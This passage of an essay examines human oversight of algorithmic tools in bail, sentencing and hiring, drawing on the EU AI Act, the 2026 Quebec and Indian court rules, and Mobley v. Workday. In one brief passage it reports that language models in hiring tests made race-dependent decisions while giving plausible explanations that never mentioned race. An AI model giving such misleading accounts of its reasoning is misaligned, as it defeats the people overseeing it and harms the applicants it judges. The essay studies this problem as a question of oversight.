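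The GDPR does not cover criminal courts. A separate EU directive on law enforcement data similarly bans solely automated decisions unless the law authorises them and provides safeguards.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires human oversight of high-risk tools, including those that screen job applicants or help judges interpret facts and apply the law. Under Article 14, developers must design these tools so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and courts, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

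These duties are sensible, but neither article requires anyone to measure whether the oversight changes outcomes. A reviewer could be trained, have full authority to reject the tool's recommendations, and still approve every biased one. A supplier might also argue that a tool which only summarises files does preparatory work, which the Act can exempt from the high-risk duties. But a summary that leaves out the reason for a missed court date can affect a bail decision as much as a score can.

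### Court rules from 2026

Several courts adopted or proposed their own rules on AI in 2026. The Court of Québec's *Judges' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* announced common guidelines for judges at every level of the province's courts (summarised in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*, 2026). *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026) describes a policy that the Indian court issued in April. The most detailed text is the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft published for comment in June. It was still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026).

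| Rules | Judges may use AI for | Judges may not use AI for |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec guidelines | Certain supporting tasks | Replacing their reasoning, assessment of evidence or deliberation |
| Gujarat policy | Research, translation, administration | Decisions, reasoning, drafting orders, bail or sentencing |
| Indian national draft | Transcription, translation, research and summaries, with approval and supervision | Risk scores for any purpose, or outcomes reached by an algorithm alone |

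Scroll reports that the Gujarat ban applies even if a judge reviews the AI's output. The ban therefore doesn't depend on the judge noticing bias, which people are bad at. But it would be hard to enforce against a judge who privately asks a chatbot for an opinion. The Alternative Law Forum cites a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44% of responding judges already used tools such as ChatGPT for work, while only 9% had received any training or information about AI.

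India's national draft treats risk scores more harshly than language models, which is odd given the evidence. It bans AI scores for flight risk, reoffending, bail eligibility or credibility, and no authority may relax the ban. It does allow AI output on sentencing questions, provided a judge treats the output as advice and evaluates the case independently. A court could therefore have to give up a score like the PSA, whose points anyone can check, while still asking a language model about a sentence. (The PSA might escape on a technicality, because the draft defines AI as a system that learns and a fixed points table doesn't.)

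The draft bans opaque systems where someone's liberty is at stake. But it counts a system as explainable if it can provide, on request, an account of its reasoning that a non-specialist can understand. A language model can always write such an account. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, models' decisions changed with the applicant's race, but the clear, plausible reasons they gave never mentioned it.

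In a 2026 Quebec case, an arbitrator's reasons relied on legal decisions that did not exist. This led the Superior Court to conclude that he had effectively delegated his authority to an AI tool, and it set aside his award. The law firm BLG (2026) reads the ruling as permitting AI assistance but prohibiting delegation. Blake (2026) draws a stricter lesson, stated in her title, *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*. BLG's reading seems closer to the ruling, since the judge avoided a general ban.

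The fake cases exposed the arbitrator because anyone could look them up. If he had copied a biased assessment of a witness, the award would probably have looked normal. A rule against delegation is therefore much easier to enforce when the tool invents law than when it is biased.

### Who is liable in the Workday case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and says every employer rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. His résumé lists a degree from Morehouse, one of the colleges Karvonen and Marks used to signal race. Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers in 2023, so the case tests whether a tool's supplier can be liable when its customers make the final decisions.

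In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main federal claims to proceed. Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, but held that it could be liable as an "agent" of employers that had delegated part of their screening to its software. Employers can't avoid liability by delegating the screening either.

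Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a supplier secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the supplier can't be liable as their agent, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. She also saw no basis in the law for treating software differently from a human screener, since what matters is the job the employer has delegated.

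Workday then argued that its software makes no recommendations, partly on the ground that it can't reject anyone without the employer taking part. In a 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Lin answered that a tool can participate in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone. One Workday feature, for example, rates how well an applicant's skills match a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If such ratings disadvantage older applicants, they compete on unequal terms no matter how much weight each employer gives the ratings. Lin let applicants over 40 join a collective age discrimination claim on a preliminary basis.

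In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss most of the newer claims against Workday, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One of them is that the software treats gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability. Workday denies all the claims and says its tools consider only qualifications.

Although the case began in 2023, it is still at an early stage, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse class status for the other claims. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

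Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people join a lawsuit like this when employers keep rejecting them, so their experiences would look similar whether or not the tool was biased. A proper test would compare all applicants, including those who got interviews.

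Such a test may be impossible for age. Workday notes that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the case data doesn't include it. If nobody records which groups applicants belong to, neither victims nor an honest supplier can show whether a tool is biased.

Since October 2026, a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

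### Facts the tool lacks and reasons a lawyer can attack

The simplest argument for a human decision is that the tool doesn't have all the relevant information. The PSA counts the shoplifter's missed court date but has no place to record why he missed it, whereas a judge can ask him and learn that his bus broke down.

A hearing lets a defendant correct a mistake or answer an accusation before he goes to jail. Language models weaken the argument for leaving the decision to a judge, because they can read a letter about a bus breakdown, but they can use only what someone has put into the prompt. The strongest objection is that judges often use extra facts badly, as most of the bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did when they overrode the algorithm. Those poor overrides are a reason to tell judges which facts have been useful in past cases, but they don't show that defendants should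 lose the chance to present facts.

A person can also give reasons that someone else can challenge. But a judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones, as the 1975 bail study suggested. It is easier to investigate what influences a tool's output, because an auditor can run the same file a thousand times with different names, which would be impractical with a judge.

A judge's reasons can be useful even when they don't describe how she reached her decision, because they commit her to a position that others can challenge on its merits. If she writes that she jailed a shoplifter because he has no fixed address, his lawyer can produce a lease. If she gives a reason the law doesn't allow, a higher court can reverse her without knowing whether she was sincere.

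The ease of auditing a tool is a good reason to audit it, but it doesn't justify letting the tool decide. How easy a tool is to audit also depends on access. Outsiders can't inspect COMPAS's formula, and most of the British justice tools that Sargeant reviewed had no public evaluation.

### Accountability and the choice of threshold

Unlike a risk score, a judge can be reversed by a higher court and, in many American states, voted out. But this accountability can make a judge's decisions worse. For example, bail judges up for re-election followed more recommendations to detain people just before the vote. A judge who fears blame for a released defendant's next crime has little reason to worry about detaining people who would have caused no trouble, because nobody finds out who they were.

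Making the judge solely responsible can also protect everyone else from blame. India's draft places accountability for a decision made with AI "exclusively" on the officer who made it. That discourages judges from blaming the software, but the judge didn't choose the training data, set the threshold or sign the contract. The draft separately defines suppliers as accountable for their systems' accuracy and fairness, but Lin's approach in the Workday case seems better because several parties can be liable, each for what it controlled.

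Someone also has to make the value judgments that data can't settle, such as how many harmless people a court should be willing to jail to prevent one crime. A legislature could set that threshold once, in public, and apply it to everyone, though defenders of human decisions often treat the need for value judgments as a reason to leave each case to a judge. A public threshold might be fairer than having each judge apply a private one that nobody has voted on.

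This objection is largely right. The choice of a general threshold needs a human being, but not a new one in every courtroom. What it leaves out is that the harm of jail differs between defendants. Under Corbett-Davies and Goel's rule, the threshold for detention is c/b, the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. This invented example keeps the benefit at 10 for two defendants with the same 60% risk:

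| | Harm of detention (c) | Threshold (c/b) | Decision at 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alone, has no job to lose | 5 | 50% | Detain |
| Would lose his job and his home | 8 | 80% | Release |

A single risk threshold of 50% would jail every defendant above it, regardless of how much detention would harm each one. A legislature could write exceptions for defendants who would lose a job or home, but it can't list everything that makes detention unusually harmful, so a judge needs some room to depart from the rule. That discretion also lets a judge be more moved by harm to one group than to another. In Virginia, judges' discretion helped young defendants and seems to have hurt Black defendants.

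### One tool's bias in many decisions

If many institutions use the same tool, a person it treats unfairly may be turned away by all of them. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same qualified applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five follow one tool that gives an applicant the same result every time, the chance is 1 in 5. An audit of any single employer would not reveal this difference, because each employer's error rate is the same in both cases.

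Real employers fall somewhere in between, because their jobs and settings differ. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each switches on and configures the disputed features itself. Still, Labor and Employment Law Insights reports Workday's own figure of about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period covered by the age claim. That number includes every rejection through the platform, not just those its AI may have influenced. A defendant could face something similar if courts used one score at his bail hearing, sentencing and parole review.

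Human judges can share a prejudice even without using a single formula. One advantage of a central tool is that someone can find its bias and fix it everywhere at once. A state that uses one tool could collect enough files to detect a moderate bias fairly quickly, whereas a single judge might take years to produce enough.

A shared tool is better than many judges with hidden biases if somebody tests it for bias and can act on the result. Otherwise, it spreads its mistakes faster. Scale is therefore mostly a reason to monitor the tool. It is a reason to leave the decision to people only if their judgments differ from the tool's, since a thousand recruiters who all accept its ranking would reproduce its bias.

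### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

The most serious challenge to the whole rule comes from Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with Chen. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by helping governments justify adopting faulty tools. An agency can answer any complaint about a tool by saying that a human makes the final decision, then blame that human when something goes wrong.

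Plenty of evidence supports the first part of his argument. Volunteers mostly followed severely biased hiring advice, and the participants in his own experiment responded more strongly to higher risk scores when the defendant was Black. The second part is harder to test, but it fits some of what tool makers say. Workday argues in its defence that its customers make the hiring decisions, and SCHUFA said the same about banks. SCC Online reports a related complaint from critics of Victor, an AI tool that sorts appeals for clerks at Brazil's highest court. They say it is difficult to separate a human decision from software's subtle influence on it.

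Green wants an agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to get public approval. He doesn't conclude that the tools should decide alone. India's draft starts from nearly the opposite position, a presumption in favour of adopting AI. It makes courts give written reasons for refusing AI, though it also requires an impact assessment before approval.

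Human review works in some places. The Dane County judge imposed less unnecessary cash bail than the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone would have, and child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania narrowed a tool's racial gap. The critique therefore goes too far if it treats all human review as a failure, and an institution needs evidence of how well its own reviewers perform.

A court that rejects every tool lacking perfect evidence may also preserve a bad status quo, because it still relies on judges who may be biased and whose decisions nobody measures either. The fair comparison is between current decisions and decisions made with the tool under the planned safeguards. Green is right that the agency should have to produce that comparison, because defendants lack the data and time to do so.

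### What "inform" has to mean in practice

Suppose the shoplifter's court wants to use the PSA as real decision support. The judge should read the file, hear both lawyers and record a provisional decision with a one-line reason before she sees the score. In earlier experiments, this order reduced unequal responses by race but didn't remove them. None of the rules described above clearly requires this order. India's draft calls for "independent judicial evaluation" but doesn't specify that it should come before the AI's output.

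The score should come with specific information about its limits. The judge should be told what share of people with this score were arrested again in this county, how often the tool wrongly flagged members of each group, and which facts it leaves out. This would help her more than a general warning that the tool may be biased. If the court doesn't have these numbers, it should say so on the same page as the score.

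The judge then makes her final decision and records her reasons, whether or not she agrees with the tool. Requiring reasons only when she overrides the tool would probably discourage overrides, as extra work did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The reasons should be about the defendant, so "high PSA score" would not be enough.

Recording the provisional decision has another benefit, because it shows when the tool changed the judge's mind. This invented log covers cases in which judges first chose release and the tool then recommended jail:

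| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first chose release, tool recommended jail | 100 | 100 |
| Judge changed the decision to jail | 40 | 25 |
| Judge kept the decision to release | 60 | 75 |

The tool's harsh advice changed decisions more often for group A. An ordinary count of overrides would not separate these cases from those in which the judge would have jailed the defendant anyway. The difference between groups helps the court choose which decisions to check for bias, but it does not prove bias, since group A's cases might have been more serious. A central office would have to make this comparison, because one judge sees too few cases.

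The office also needs to track new arrests and missed court dates by group, but it will face the selective labels problem, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. It could partly solve this by continuing to hide the score in a random share of cases, as Dane County did in its trial. That would show whether the tool still changes decisions and errors years after its introduction. Virginia's judges seemed to use their scores less over time, so a good result from the first year might not last.

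A defendant can't appeal against advice he doesn't know about, so his lawyer should get the inputs, the score and the judge's provisional decision. The lawyer should be able to correct a mistake within days, since the defendant may be in jail while he waits. The higher court should then consider the case without assuming the score is right. If the tool is a language model, the lawyer also needs the full prompt and the model's version, and should be able to have the file run again with another name. The AI Act will give people in the EU a right to an explanation of a high-risk tool's role in certain decisions, but the explanation will help them only if someone can act on it.

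All this takes time, which a busy bail court may not have. If a judge has two minutes per defendant and no chance to form a view, the score will often settle the decision, whatever its legal status. The court should then either make more time or stop using the tool for those hearings.

If hiring software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50, no person ever considers the other 950, even though a person chooses everyone the company hires. The employer could have recruiters regularly read a random sample of low-ranked applications without seeing the ranking, and compare their choices by group. If the recruiters would have interviewed many of these applicants, the ranking is screening out good candidates. If this happens more often to one group, the employer has found a bias that reviewing the top 50 could not reveal.

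Someone other than the judge or recruiter should have the power to withdraw a tool. They should withdraw it if the institution can't measure errors by group, the supplier won't allow tests, or people have no realistic chance to disagree with it. They should also withdraw it if the safeguards work but the tool still doesn't improve decisions. Virginia's risk score ranked offenders only slightly better than guessing, so even careful review could not have drawn much useful information from it. Withdrawing a tool leaves the judges' own biases in place, so the court should keep recording decisions and outcomes by group afterwards.
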